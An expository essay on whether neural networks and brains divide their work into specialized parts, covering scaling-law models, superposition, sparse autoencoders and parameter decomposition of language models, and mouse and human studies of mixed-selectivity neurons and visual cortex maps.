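*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers a quantitative version of the idea of many separate parts. It proposes that a network's knowledge and skills come in discrete chunks, or quanta, and that networks learn the most frequently used chunks first. The proposal is meant to explain why a language model's error falls smoothly, following a power law, as the model and its training data grow, while particular abilities can appear suddenly.

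Suppose the *k*-th most used chunk is used with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^(1 + α), where α is positive. Once a network has learned the *n* most used chunks, its remaining avoidable error comes from the rest, whose frequencies add up to roughly a constant times 1/*n*^α. If the number of chunks a network can hold grows in proportion to its size, this error falls as size^(−α).

Adding data reduces the error more slowly than enlarging the network does. A network needs enough examples of a chunk to learn it, and rarer chunks seldom appear in the data, so *n* grows only as data^(1/(1 + α)) and the error falls as data^(−α/(1 + α)). When α is 1, halving the remaining error takes either a network twice the size or four times as much data.

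The model's fit to real networks is mixed. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that it predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how fast error falls during training. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives similar chunks from first principles, but its theory suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel, not one after another. The theory also covers conditions in which error depends on how finely a network can approximate the data as a whole. A power law is therefore weak evidence that a network contains discrete parts.

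### Three features in two neurons

Better evidence has to come from inside the network, where single neurons are often a poor guide. Some neurons in language models respond mainly to one subject, but many respond to things with nothing obvious in common. The usual explanation is superposition. Features are the properties of the input that a network keeps track of. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* says this line of research assumes that a network represents each feature as a direction, which is a fixed pattern of activity across neurons, and that it can store more of these directions than it has neurons.

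For example, two neurons can represent three features. Faces could have the pattern (1, 0), food (−0.5, 0.87) and text (−0.5, −0.87), where each number is a neuron's activity relative to its resting level and so can be negative. Drawn as arrows, these patterns have equal length and are 120 degrees apart. Multiplying each neuron's activity by a feature's entry for that neuron and adding the results shows how strongly the feature is present.

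| What is present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Face reading | Food reading | Text reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Food | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Text | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Face and food | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the network sets negative readings to zero, two neurons can represent three features without mixing them up, as long as the features never occur together. When a face and food appear at once, both readings drop to half. When all three features appear, the activity cancels out. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at a time.

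An experimenter who recorded from neuron 1 would see its activity change for faces, food and text, and would probably call it a generalist. Switching it off would eliminate the reading for faces and reduce the readings for food and text by a quarter. This interference between features is unavoidable with only two neurons, but it shrinks as networks grow. Two random directions among *n* neurons typically overlap by about 1/√*n*, which is 0.01 for 10,000 neurons. A large network can therefore hold many more features than it has neurons, with little interference between them.

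### Recovering the patterns

Researchers who suspect superposition try to recover the hidden patterns with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train on the activity of a larger one. Write *x* for the activity of all the neurons in one layer at one moment. The SAE's encoder turns *x* into a longer list *f*, with one number for each component:

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ).

Each row of *W*ₑ is a template that the encoder compares with the activity. The numbers in *b*ₑ set how close the match must be, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero, so that most components can be fully off. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activity from the components:

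*x̂* = *W*ₔ*f* + *b*ₔ.

Each column of *W*ₔ is the pattern across neurons that belongs to one component, and *b*ₔ is a constant background. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimize

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ*f*.

The squared difference between real and rebuilt activity is the reconstruction error, which stops the SAE from discarding information. The other term is a penalty equal to the summed activity of all the components multiplied by λ, which favors having few components active at a time. Designers usually fix the length of each column of *W*ₔ at 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty to almost nothing by making *f* tiny and the columns huge.

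In the two-neuron network, an SAE could use the neurons as components, with a separate component for negative activity. It would reconstruct everything perfectly, but the penalty for food would be 0.5λ + 0.87λ, or 1.37λ. With the three feature patterns as components, the reconstruction is just as good and the penalty for food is only λ. So the penalty favors the features over the neurons. It also makes the component values slightly too low. With λ at 0.1, the best value for a component that should be 1 is 0.95, because the added reconstruction error is smaller than the reduction in the penalty.

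Some components that SAEs find are active on a large share of inputs. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that removing the directions these components occupied and training new SAEs made such components much less likely to reappear. This suggests that they reflect the network's own activity rather than a failure of training. Some track position in the text and others track part of speech. The claim that any input uses only a few parts must therefore allow for some parts that are in use much of the time.

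### When a recoverable feature is not a used one

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Goodfire, argues that the features researchers can recover from a network's activity are not necessarily the variables it computes with. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, Bushnaq's former employer, gives simple examples. In one, a network receives pairs of numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but it handles the two numbers separately, without using the curve. The curve still appears in the network's activity, and a researcher could easily mistake it for something the network has learned. SAEs can find readable components even in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

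In another example, a network is given pictures of blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers use color and shape independently. An SAE with four components could learn one each for blue, red, square and circle, with two active for every picture, or one for each combination, with only one active. The penalty favors the combinations, so the SAE learns a "blue square" component that doesn't correspond to anything the network uses.

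This matters for counting specialized parts. With ten colors and ten shapes, the same activity could come from twenty broad parts or a hundred narrow ones. A larger set of examples may lead an SAE to the broad parts, but activity in one layer cannot show which set the network uses. Bushnaq also doubts there has to be a single set. A network might store a thousand animals as combinations of fifty attributes such as size and furriness, with some circuits using "elephant" and others using "furry". No single list of components would describe both kinds of circuit simply.

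Some researchers who replied to *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* thought the title went too far. They argued that changing a component's activity and checking whether the output changes as expected should expose features that the network ignores. One added that it would be a great achievement to know that a network represents red and square, even if the network divides things up differently. The post's defenders answered that a component can affect the output merely because it resembles the real variable, though they conceded that their examples were not conclusive. The point about red and square is fair if the aim is to monitor a network, but it helps much less with learning how specialized the network's parts are.

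The objection also applies to brain scans. Khosla and colleagues derived the food component from voxel responses alone, so it could reflect the statistical structure of meal photographs. They balanced the categories of images, but that could not show that the rest of the brain uses the component as a unit.

### Looking for parts in the weights

A network computes with its weights, so some researchers now look for its parts there. Braun and colleagues, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), treated all the weights of a network as one long list of numbers and searched for simpler lists that add up to it. Each simpler list is a part, which can involve any number of neurons and share them with other parts. To judge which parts mattered for an input, their method used attribution, an estimate of how much each part contributes to the output. These estimates are often far from the true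 causal effect, so *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) instead removed parts at random and checked the effect on the output.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, present the latest version and the first to cover a whole language model. They write each table of weights *W* as a sum of very simple tables,

*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + *u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

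Each term detects one pattern, *v*, in the incoming activity and adds another pattern, *u*, to the outgoing activity in proportion to how strongly *v* is present. The sum can have more terms than the table has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition. For each word of each text, a separate network estimates each term's importance on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then weakens or removes the unimportant terms in many combinations and requires the model's predictions to stay nearly the same. Some combinations are random, and a search procedure picks others to disrupt the predictions as much as possible. Further penalties favor using few terms at a time and splitting up terms that are used for many different inputs.

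Testing so many combinations rules out a cheat. One could invent a separate component for each sentence that gives the right output for it, and declare all the others irrelevant there. Each input would then use only one component, which is as sparse as possible, but the components would reveal nothing about the network. This scheme fails once the components for other sentences must also leave the output unchanged.

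Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a small language model with 67 million weights. They made 38,912 components available, of which 9,972 came into use. An average position in a text needed 205 of those 9,972, or 2.1%. Many had a recognizable role. For example, one mattered at the word "it", another at "and", "or" and "but", and another at words for times and places.

Attention heads, the built-in devices a language model uses to fetch information from earlier words, are the natural units for comparison. In the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied most closely, none of the components that determine which words receive attention belonged to a single head. Removing one component sharply reduced attention to recent words in several heads at once. This is direct evidence that a network's working parts can span several of its built-in units. The same component was important at 96.7%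 of positions, so it is another part in almost constant use.

The number of parts also seems to depend on the network rather than the method. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available components eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. With rival methods that decompose activity, the number in use rose almost as fast as the number available, because those methods kept splitting broad components into narrower ones.

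The decomposition still leaves out much of what the network learned. With random removals, the decomposed model predicts text about as well as the original did after 27% of its training. With only the important components left in place, the figure is about 8 to 12%, which compares well with the 10% scored by an SAE of 16 million components for a single layer of OpenAI's GPT-4. The supposedly irrelevant components can also do harm together. A 20-step search for damaging combinations found ones that shifted the predictions moderately (0.83 on a standard measure of divergence), and a 320-step search found ones that ruined them (40.2). Bushnaq and colleagues think some of this is random interference that a good explanation may ignore, but they have no settled rule for how much.

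They also assumed that a network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, and they trained the method to find components that fit this assumption. The 2.1% figure is therefore partly a result of how they trained the method. It is evidence only to the extent that the model still works when the other 98% is removed.

### Networks with few connections

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes training networks with far fewer connections to avoid the tangle found in ordinary ones. In the accompanying paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models on computer code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many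 jobs.

Gao and colleagues then gave the models 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. In that circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and the model still does the task when everything else is frozen at its average activity. Across the tasks, removing only the circuits badly hurts performance.

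Another circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. This hints that ordinary models may use the same method, though two different mechanisms could fail in the same way.

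Individual weights are also easier to explain in these sparse networks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule for when the removal matters. A rule passed only if it accounted for at least three quarters of the effect on new text and applied to no more than half of all positions. In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights reliably had such a rule, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. The low figures for ordinary networks fit the claim that their parts are spread out. But even in the sparse networks, most nonzero weights had no short explanation.

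Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues have not scaled them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. But making connections scarce did bring the models' parts closer to single neurons. Connections are also scarce in the brain, where a neuron in the cortex has only thousands of them among billions of possible partners, and each takes up space and uses energy. A brain's parts may therefore be less spread out over its neurons than ordinary language models would suggest.

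### From text to minds

Michaud, citing *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), notes that researchers have not agreed on a "right" way to decompose a network, which makes the picture hard to falsify. A defender can blame the method if it fails to find parts that are simple and seldom active, and a skeptic can suspect something like the one-part-per-sentence cheat if a method succeeds. The picture becomes testable only if researchers decide beforehand how much of its performance a network must keep after they remove everything they have declared irrelevant. At present, the best decomposition of even a small language model would pass a lenient version of that test and fail a strict one.

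Even if language models decompose as Michaud expects, this supports a conclusion about minds only if a network that learns to predict text divides up the work as people do when they write it. The quotation-mark circuit is a good reason to be wary of that assumption. It exists because the programming language requires matching marks, but many code editors insert the closing mark automatically, so the programmer's brain may never have handled it.

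Much of the structure in text comes from the world people write about. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* derives a power law of subtasks from a general model of how data points cluster, and the derivation doesn't require that a mind produced the data. A network trained on weather records would presumably develop one part for fog and another for thunderstorms, because these occur separately in the atmosphere. Networks trained on data without human authors would be a useful control. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to decompose models of biological data next. If those models split into rarely used parts as readily as language models do, the split in language models is little evidence about minds in particular.

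A language model also has to predict text by many different people, including cardiologists, sailors and tax lawyers, in dozens of languages. It may keep separate parts for kinds of knowledge that no single writer combines. Training one network on everyone's writing could therefore make a mind look more divided than any individual's is, the opposite of how averaging brain scans across people can hide specialization.

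The premise might still hold for some abilities. Grammar and reasoning about other people's beliefs, for instance, probably depend more on how minds work than fog does. But even a mind that divides its work like a language model would not need specialized tissue, since its parts could share the same neurons. Researchers with better electrodes would then keep finding cells that respond to many things, as they would if most neurons were true generalists. To distinguish these possibilities, they would have to test whether a few patterns account for the brain's activity at each moment, and whether other abilities survive when one pattern is disrupted. Some have begun the first test by applying SAEs to brain recordings. Surgeons' electrodes cannot be used for the second, because the current affects all the neurons near the tip, whichever patterns they belong to.

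## The case that most neurons are generalists and functions are spread out

With better electrodes, researchers have found many neurons that respond to several things at once. Liam Paninski, a statistician and neuroscientist at Columbia University, points out in The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* that studies with a single electrode could miss the quieter neighbors of a specialized cell. On this view, most neurons are generalists, and most functions draw on neurons in many regions.

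Those are separate claims, though the same researchers tend to hold both. A function could be spread over the whole brain and still depend on a few dedicated neurons in each region. A small region could also be the only one that performs a function, even if each of its neurons responds to several of the variables that function requires.

### Looking for types of neuron

Posani, Wang and colleagues asked whether the neurons within an area of the mouse cortex fall into distinct types. They posted their paper, *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, as a preprint in 2024, and Nature published the final version in July 2026. The recordings came from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium that trained mice in many laboratories on the same task. A pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel with its front paws to bring the pattern to the center.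 A correct turn earned water. For stretches of 20 to 100 trials, the pattern appeared on one side 80% of the time, so a mouse that noticed this could make a good guess when the pattern was too faint to see.

Posani and colleagues used a statistical model to describe each of 13,733 neurons from 43 areas with eight numbers. These measure how strongly the neuron's activity depended on the side and contrast of the pattern, the current bias toward one side, the mouse's choice, whether the mouse earned water, and its wheel, whisker and licking movements. The researchers dropped neurons whose activity these variables predicted poorly, then treated each remaining neuron as a point in an eight-dimensional space. Neurons of the same type should lie close together, with gaps between types.

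A standard algorithm divided the points into groups, and a score showed how well separated the groups were. For each neuron it is

s = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

where *a* is the neuron's average distance from the rest of its group and *b* is its distance from the nearest other group. A neuron with distances of 1 and 4 scores 0.75, while one with distances of 4 and 5 scores only 0.2.

An area can get a high average score without having types, because the algorithm divides any cloud of points into groups, and a long, thin cloud divides into fairly distinct ones. So Posani and colleagues generated artificial neurons from a single bell-shaped cloud that matched the real data in its center, its number of points and its spread in each direction. They ran the whole procedure on many such clouds and concluded that an area had types only if its real neurons scored significantly higher.

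The test included only areas with at least 50 usable neurons, about 20 of the 43. Three passed: the primary visual area, the primary auditory area and the part of the primary touch area that represents the forelimb. Clustering was also weaker in areas farther from the senses, as ranked by the direction of their connections (a correlation of −0.63). In the anterior cingulate, a frontal area, the algorithm found groups that were no better than those formed by artificial neurons from a single cloud. The groups still looked convincing, including one that followed whisker movement and another that followed the pattern's side and the mouse's choice.

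These results don't show whether each neuron is a generalist, because the test measures only whether neurons form types. Neurons that each prefer one angle of line, with preferences spread evenly over all angles, form no types even though each is narrowly tuned. Neurons that all respond to the same blend of light and sound would form a type, but none would be a specialist. The three areas that passed the test somewhat resemble the second case. In the primary visual area, one group of neurons followed whisker movement, another followed the bias toward one side, and a third combined side, contrast and choice. In the auditory area, reward and whisker movement separated the groups most.

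Other researchers have found distinct types of neurons in areas far from the senses. In 2019 Junya Hirokawa and colleagues reported that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of rats, a frontal area involved in valuing outcomes, fall into groups that each follow a single variable, such as the rat's confidence in its decision. The neurons that send their output to the striatum all followed one variable, the overall value of an option. This link between response and wiring is hard to dismiss as a quirk of the clustering algorithm. A looser standard probably doesn't explain the disagreement with Posani and colleagues, who modeled their artificial clouds on the ones Hirokawa's team had used. But the two studies used different animals, brain areas and tasks. The Transmitter also cites research by Benjamin Hayden's team in which risky choices engaged a diverse population of neurons instead of a distinct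 group for value.

The rats' task was richer than the mice's wheel-turning because it combined judging a stimulus with weighing rewards. Posani and colleagues call the simplicity of the mouse task the main limitation of their study. The animals performed a single task, often after long overtraining, and research on artificial networks suggests that distinct groups of neurons are necessary for complex tasks but not for simple ones. A neuron specialized for recognizing other mice would have no other mice to respond to in this experiment. The analysis would either exclude it or include it because of some weak response to whisking or licking, in which case it would look like a generalist. Stefano Fusi, one of the senior researchers, told The Transmitter that neurons might respond differently in a more emotional, real-world situation.

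### Mixed neurons in recognizable areas

Neurons within an area rarely formed types, but *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, a press release from Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute, reports that the researchers could tell from a neuron's responses, with surprising accuracy, which large division of the cortex it came from. Lorenzo Posani compares this to a map of voters, which shows clear regions of opinion from a distance but a mix of opinions up close.

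Two brain areas can differ clearly even if neither contains distinct types of neurons. Suppose sensitivity to whisker movement averages 2 in one area and 5 in another, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Within each area, the neurons form a single continuous distribution, so there are no separate types. Yet assigning every neuron above 3.5 to the second area and the rest to the first would be right 93% of the time, and pooling the two areas would produce two clear clusters.

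Posani and colleagues found much the same thing when they pooled areas that had shown no types of neuron on their own. Types appeared when they combined the motor and touch areas or the whole cortex, but not when they combined only the prefrontal areas. Some of this change may be statistical, because pooling adds neurons, which makes faint clusters easier to detect. Strongly connected areas also had similar average responses, which suggests that differences between areas reflect how the cortex is wired.

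These results don't contradict Kanwisher's main claim, which is about regions rather than the neurons within them. Posani and colleagues mention preliminary fMRI results from her group that agree with theirs. Her group found distinct kinds of response across large stretches of the visual and auditory systems, but not inside the category-selective regions, where fMRI could easily have missed them.

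Face patches are harder to reconcile with the idea that neuron types are rare outside primary sensory areas. Even by Shi and colleagues' lower estimate, about half of the responsive cells in a macaque face patch prefer faces. Monkeys may differ from mice. The stimuli may also matter, since the monkeys saw faces among many other images, while the mice saw one kind of pattern in two places. Fusi's group is now working with researchers at Caltech to look for neuron types in people.

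### Signals across the whole brain

Evidence that functions are spread out comes from the same consortium. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Angelaki, Benson and colleagues, 2025) presents recordings that 12 laboratories made with 699 probe insertions in 139 mice, covering 279 areas from the cortex to the hindbrain. The often-quoted total of 621,733 neurons includes signals in which the software could not separate one neuron from its neighbors. The main analyses covered 201 regions and used 62,857 of the 75,708 well-isolated neurons.

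| Variable | Regions whose combined activity predicted it | Regions where single neurons followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the pattern | 40 of 201 | 19 of 201 |
| Upcoming choice | 172 of 201 | 120 of 201 |
| Feedback (water or an error noise) | 198 of 201 | 193 of 201 |
| Wheel speed | 163 of 201 | not tested |

The two columns differ partly because the variables are correlated. Trained mice usually turn the wheel in the correct direction, so activity that follows only the choice will also predict which side the pattern was on. The single-neuron test avoids this by comparing trials that differ in one variable and match on the others. It is the better guide to what a region represents, although it can miss a weak signal shared by many neurons.

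By that test, responses to the pattern were fairly local, mostly in visual areas, the visual thalamus and parts of the midbrain. Choice signals were far more widespread and were strongest in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum rather than the cortex. However, only 4% of neurons followed the upcoming choice, and 0.5% followed the side of the pattern. A signal can therefore be present in most regions but absent from nearly all neurons, which is much better evidence that functions are spread out than that each neuron takes part in most of them.

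Neural responses to feedback appeared almost everywhere in the brain, but mice also lick when they receive water. Many regions oscillated together about ten times a second, in step with the licking, after rewards but not after errors. Angelaki and colleagues could not separate the effects of reward from those of licking, and they think movement contributed more than any abstract sense of reward.

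Wheel speed needed a different precaution because it rises and falls in a similar way on every trial, so any neural activity that follows the rhythm of a trial will appear to predict it. Angelaki and colleagues tested how well the same activity predicted wheel movements from other sessions, including those of other mice, and counted only how much better it predicted movements from the real session. By this measure, activity in 81% of regions still predicted wheel speed.

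Movement signals this widespread are a real problem for the view that the brain is a set of sealed compartments, but less of a problem for the weaker view that regions have different functions. A visual neuron that fires more when the animal runs does not necessarily have a second function. It may need information about movement to interpret what the eyes see, or the whole brain may be more alert. Most of the effects were also small. In a model of single neurons, the response to correct feedback contributed more than any other event, but on average it explained less than 1% of the variation in a neuron's activity.

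Arousal could also affect the search for types. Posani and colleagues accounted for wheel, whisker and licking movements, but left out pupil size, a common measure of arousal, and general body movement because many sessions lacked the data. If arousal changes with reward or with the mouse's expectations and influences neurons all over the cortex, it could make specialists look more alike than they are.

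### What mixing makes possible

Fusi and others think mixed responses are useful. A neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to several variables or to their combinations. A simple task shows what combinations can add. Suppose a mouse should lick when it hears a tone or sees a light, but not when it gets both. Neuron *a* has an activity of 1 when there is a tone and 0 otherwise, and neuron *b* does the same for the light. A downstream neuron multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold.

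No choice of weights will work. The threshold must be at least 0, or the downstream neuron would fire when nothing happens. The weight on *a* must exceed the threshold so that the tone alone is enough, and the weight on *b* must exceed it for the same reason. The two weights added together then exceed the threshold as well, so the neuron fires when the tone and light coincide, which is exactly when it shouldn't. Adding a neuron that responds to the product *ab* solves the problem:

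| | *a* | *b* | *ab* | *a* + *b* − 2*ab* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tone only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Light only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022) explain in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* that the mixing has to be nonlinear. A neuron that only added *a* and *b* would not help, because the downstream neuron can already do that. With enough nonlinear mixtures, a simple readout can learn many different rules from the same population. Fusi points out that the animal then doesn't have to relearn everything when it switches tasks.

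There are three ways to split the four situations into two pairs: by tone, by light, and by whether exactly one of them is present. With only the neurons for *a* and *b*, a simple readout can make the first two splits. Adding the product neuron lets it make the third. Posani and colleagues applied the same idea to combinations of four variables in the wheel task. In almost every area, a simple readout could make more than 90% of the splits they tried. Their standard was lenient, since they counted a split as possible if the readout was right 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

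The primary sensory areas did about as well as the rest, even though they were the ones with types. This weakens the argument that the need for flexibility explains why types are so rare. A second measure supports the argument better. It counts roughly how many independent directions an area's activity uses to distinguish the conditions, and it rose with distance from the senses. Posani and colleagues derived an upper limit for it:

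D = *Mk*(1 + σ²)² / (1 + *M* + *k*(1 + σ²)²).

Here *M* is the number of conditions the area can tell apart, *k* is the number of types, and σ is how much neurons of the same type differ, relative to the differences between types. With 16 conditions and four perfect types (σ = 0), the limit is about 3, because all neurons of one type carry the same signal, so the area has only four distinct signals. If neurons within a type differ as much as the types do (σ = 1), the limit rises to nearly 8. The formula's predictions for real areas correlated at 0.72 with the measured values.

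Mixing also has disadvantages. Representations with fewer dimensions make it easier for an animal to apply what it has learned to a new situation, and some theoretical work suggests that separate groups of neurons need less energy and fewer connections. But Anne Churchland, a neuroscientist at UCLA, told The Transmitter that a less structured brain should be easier to organize, because its nerve fibers don't have to find precise targets. Wiring can therefore be used to argue for either view. The little evidence there is from behavior would be more convincing. In earlier work from Fusi's laboratory, the dimensionality of monkeys' brain activity dropped when they made mistakes on a memory task, though a lapse of attention might have caused both the mistakes and the drop.

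Even if most neurons are mixed, the brain's activity may still separate into distinct parts, as it does in an artificial network with superposition. Suppose two neurons have activity (1, 0) in one context and (0, 1) in another, so each neuron serves a single context. Rotating both patterns by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond in both contexts, but adding their activities and multiplying by 0.71 gives 1 in the first context and 0 in the second, so a readout can still distinguish the contexts perfectly. Posani and colleagues call this rotated arrangement implicit modularity and say it is unclear whether a search for types of neuron would detect it. Their results are therefore good evidence against dedicated groups of neurons in most areas, at least during this task, but much weaker evidence against modules made of activity patterns.

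### Networks and context

Luiz Pessoa, a neuroscientist at the University of Maryland, doubts that brain regions have functions of their own. In his book *The Entangled Brain* (2022), he argues that behavior arises from interactions among large sets of regions. A region belongs to several networks, which form and dissolve as the animal's situation changes. The amygdala, for example, is known as the brain's fear center, but it also contributes to attention and to judging the value of things. Pessoa concludes that each region serves many functions and each function involves many regions. Bertolero and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite about their 11 modules.

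The brain-wide signals for choice and movement fit Pessoa's account, but they also fit a brain made up of specialized regions that share information. Picking up a cup takes vision, memory and movement whether or not the brain's regions are specialized. A specialized region should perform the same operation in every network it joins, whereas on Pessoa's account its contribution depends on which regions it is working with. We can't distinguish the two accounts by recording that a region is active in many tasks.

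Barrett and Miller (2026), in *Categorization is 'baked' into the brain*, apply a similar idea to single neurons. They define a category as a group of things similar enough to treat as equivalent for some purpose. They think perception starts in regions that regulate the body, which produce broad plans for action based on past experience. Signals from these regions grow more detailed as they travel back toward the sensory areas. They shape incoming signals from the beginning, so the brain is already sorting what it sees by what it might do about it. In the traditional account, the brain instead starts by detecting lines and edges, assembles them into an animal with whiskers and pointed ears, matches the result to a stored idea of a cat, and then decides whether to pet it.

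The evidence for this is largely anatomical. According to Barrett and Miller, roughly 90% of the synapses in the primary visual area carry feedback from other parts of the cortex, and comparatively few carry signals from the eyes. The meaning of a neuron's activity then depends on its neural context, their term for the other neurons it is communicating with at that moment. We would expect such neurons to show mixed selectivity, and it would be misguided to search for the one feature that each neuron detects.

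However, the number of synapses does not measure their influence. Neuroscientists usually think that the less numerous inputs from the thalamus drive sensory neurons, and that many of the others adjust the response. Barrett and Miller also argue mainly against the idea that a neuron's meaning never changes, which most defenders of specialization do not need to claim. For example, the face cells that switched codes in Shi and colleagues' recordings had no fixed meaning, but their later code still applied only to faces.

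Barrett and Miller appear to contradict the mouse results on dimensionality. They hold that it falls as signals move away from the sensory areas, citing recordings from monkeys, while Posani and colleagues found that it rises. The two groups are probably measuring different things. A sensory area registers a lot of detail about a cat, and an area that keeps only "something to pet" has discarded most of it. The mice in the wheel task never saw such varied images. Their results concern how well an area separates combinations of side, contrast, whisker movement and expectation, and areas far from the senses receive more of those signals. An essay in The Transmitter similarly argues that there is probably no real disagreement in the wider debate over dimensionality, because the word has several definitions.

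### Groups of neurons that cross borders

A study using a harder task produced a result that fits neither side's view well. For *Neural activity profiles reveal overlapping, intermingled subpopulations spanning area borders*, Salimian, Grier and Kaufman (2026) trained six mice to reach for a drop of water at any of 15 positions around the snout. They used a microscope to record 39,398 neurons in the upper layers of two motor areas and three touch areas. They described the neurons by features of their responses, such as when activity began, how long it lasted and how sharply it favored some targets over others.

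The neurons fell into four groups by how they responded. All four groups occurred in all five areas, in different proportions, and where they overlapped, neurons from different groups were side by side. Yet average responses often changed abruptly at the borders on the anatomical map. Motor neurons, for instance, tended to be more sharply tuned to particular targets than touch neurons. So the borders are real, even though all four groups cross them. The editors at eLife, which published the paper, stressed its evidence for precisely delineated areas, while the title stresses the groups that span them.

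The four groups do not directly contradict the scarcity of types in the wheel task, because Posani and colleagues classified neurons by which variables they followed, while Salimian and colleagues classified them mostly by the form of their response. A group whose members respond briefly to most targets may perform a common operation, much as one class of inhibitory neuron does throughout the cortex, without being devoted to any particular ability. The experiment also only recorded the groups, so it is unclear what they contribute to reaching.

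Graded differences between areas also appear in other tasks. Tseng, Chettih and colleagues (2022), in *Shared and specialized coding across posterior cortical areas for dynamic navigation decisions*, recorded about 90,000 neurons toward the back of the cortex in mice navigating a virtual maze whose rules changed. Signals about the task and the animal's behavior were present throughout this region, but stronger in some areas than in others.

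Marie Carlén's group at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden mapped the activity of single neurons in the prefrontal cortex of mice and found that the patterns of activity did not follow the standard anatomical subdivisions. The patterns corresponded better to the hierarchy of connections among areas. The anatomical map may therefore be a good guide to function in sensory and motor areas but a poor one in the frontal lobes.

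## The case that specialized areas and continuous maps are one organization

Some vision researchers think that asking whether the brain has modules sets up a false choice, because specialized areas and continuous maps could be two descriptions of the same organization. Kanwisher and her colleagues describe the high-level visual cortex as a set of areas for faces, bodies, places and a few other categories. Supporters of a rival dimensional account describe the same tissue as overlapping smooth maps, each of which follows a property that comes in degrees, such as how animate a thing looks or how large it is in real life. On this account, a "face area" is a spot where several maps happen to take values that suit faces.

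### Reading objects from the face area

A 2001 experiment strongly influenced the dimensional account. In *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues scanned six people while they looked at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and nonsense pictures. They split each person's data into two halves and compared the patterns of activity across voxels. They counted an identification as correct if, for example, the pattern for chairs in one half resembled the pattern for chairs in the other half more than it resembled the pattern for shoes. The identifications were correct 96% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

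They then excluded every voxel that responded most strongly to either of the two categories being compared, and accuracy barely fell, to 94%. When they used only the voxels that responded most strongly to faces, accuracy was still 83%, and better than chance for every category except shoes. Haxby and colleagues concluded that the face area belongs to a much larger representation of all objects, in which weak responses matter as well as strong ones. They compared it to color vision, where a small response in the neurons for yellow and blue determines whether a red looks slightly orange or slightly violet.

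The conclusion is stronger than the data. Suppose four voxels in a face area respond like this:

| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Voxel 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Chairs | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Shoes | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

An analyst could easily tell chairs from shoes by the activity in this tissue, although it responds nearly five times as strongly to faces as to either. The rest of the brain may not use this difference, just as a network may not use a component that a sparse autoencoder recovers. Haxby and colleagues also acknowledged that their results left it unclear how brain damage could impair face recognition alone.

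Spiridon and Kanwisher published conflicting results in 2002. Cowell and Cottrell later trained a single model of the visual system on six categories of photographs, analyzed its object layer in the same way, and got results consistent with both studies. These pattern analyses are therefore a poor way to choose between the theories.

### Maps that cross the areas

Later studies used images of far more kinds of object. In *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, Contier, Baker and Hebart started with 4.7 million judgments in which people picked the odd one out of three objects. A model summarized these judgments with 66 dimensions, such as "animal-related" and "thin/flat". They then used these dimensions to predict how each voxel in three people's brains responded to 8,740 images. Many dimensions produced maps that covered large parts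 of the visual cortex and ran through several category-selective areas.

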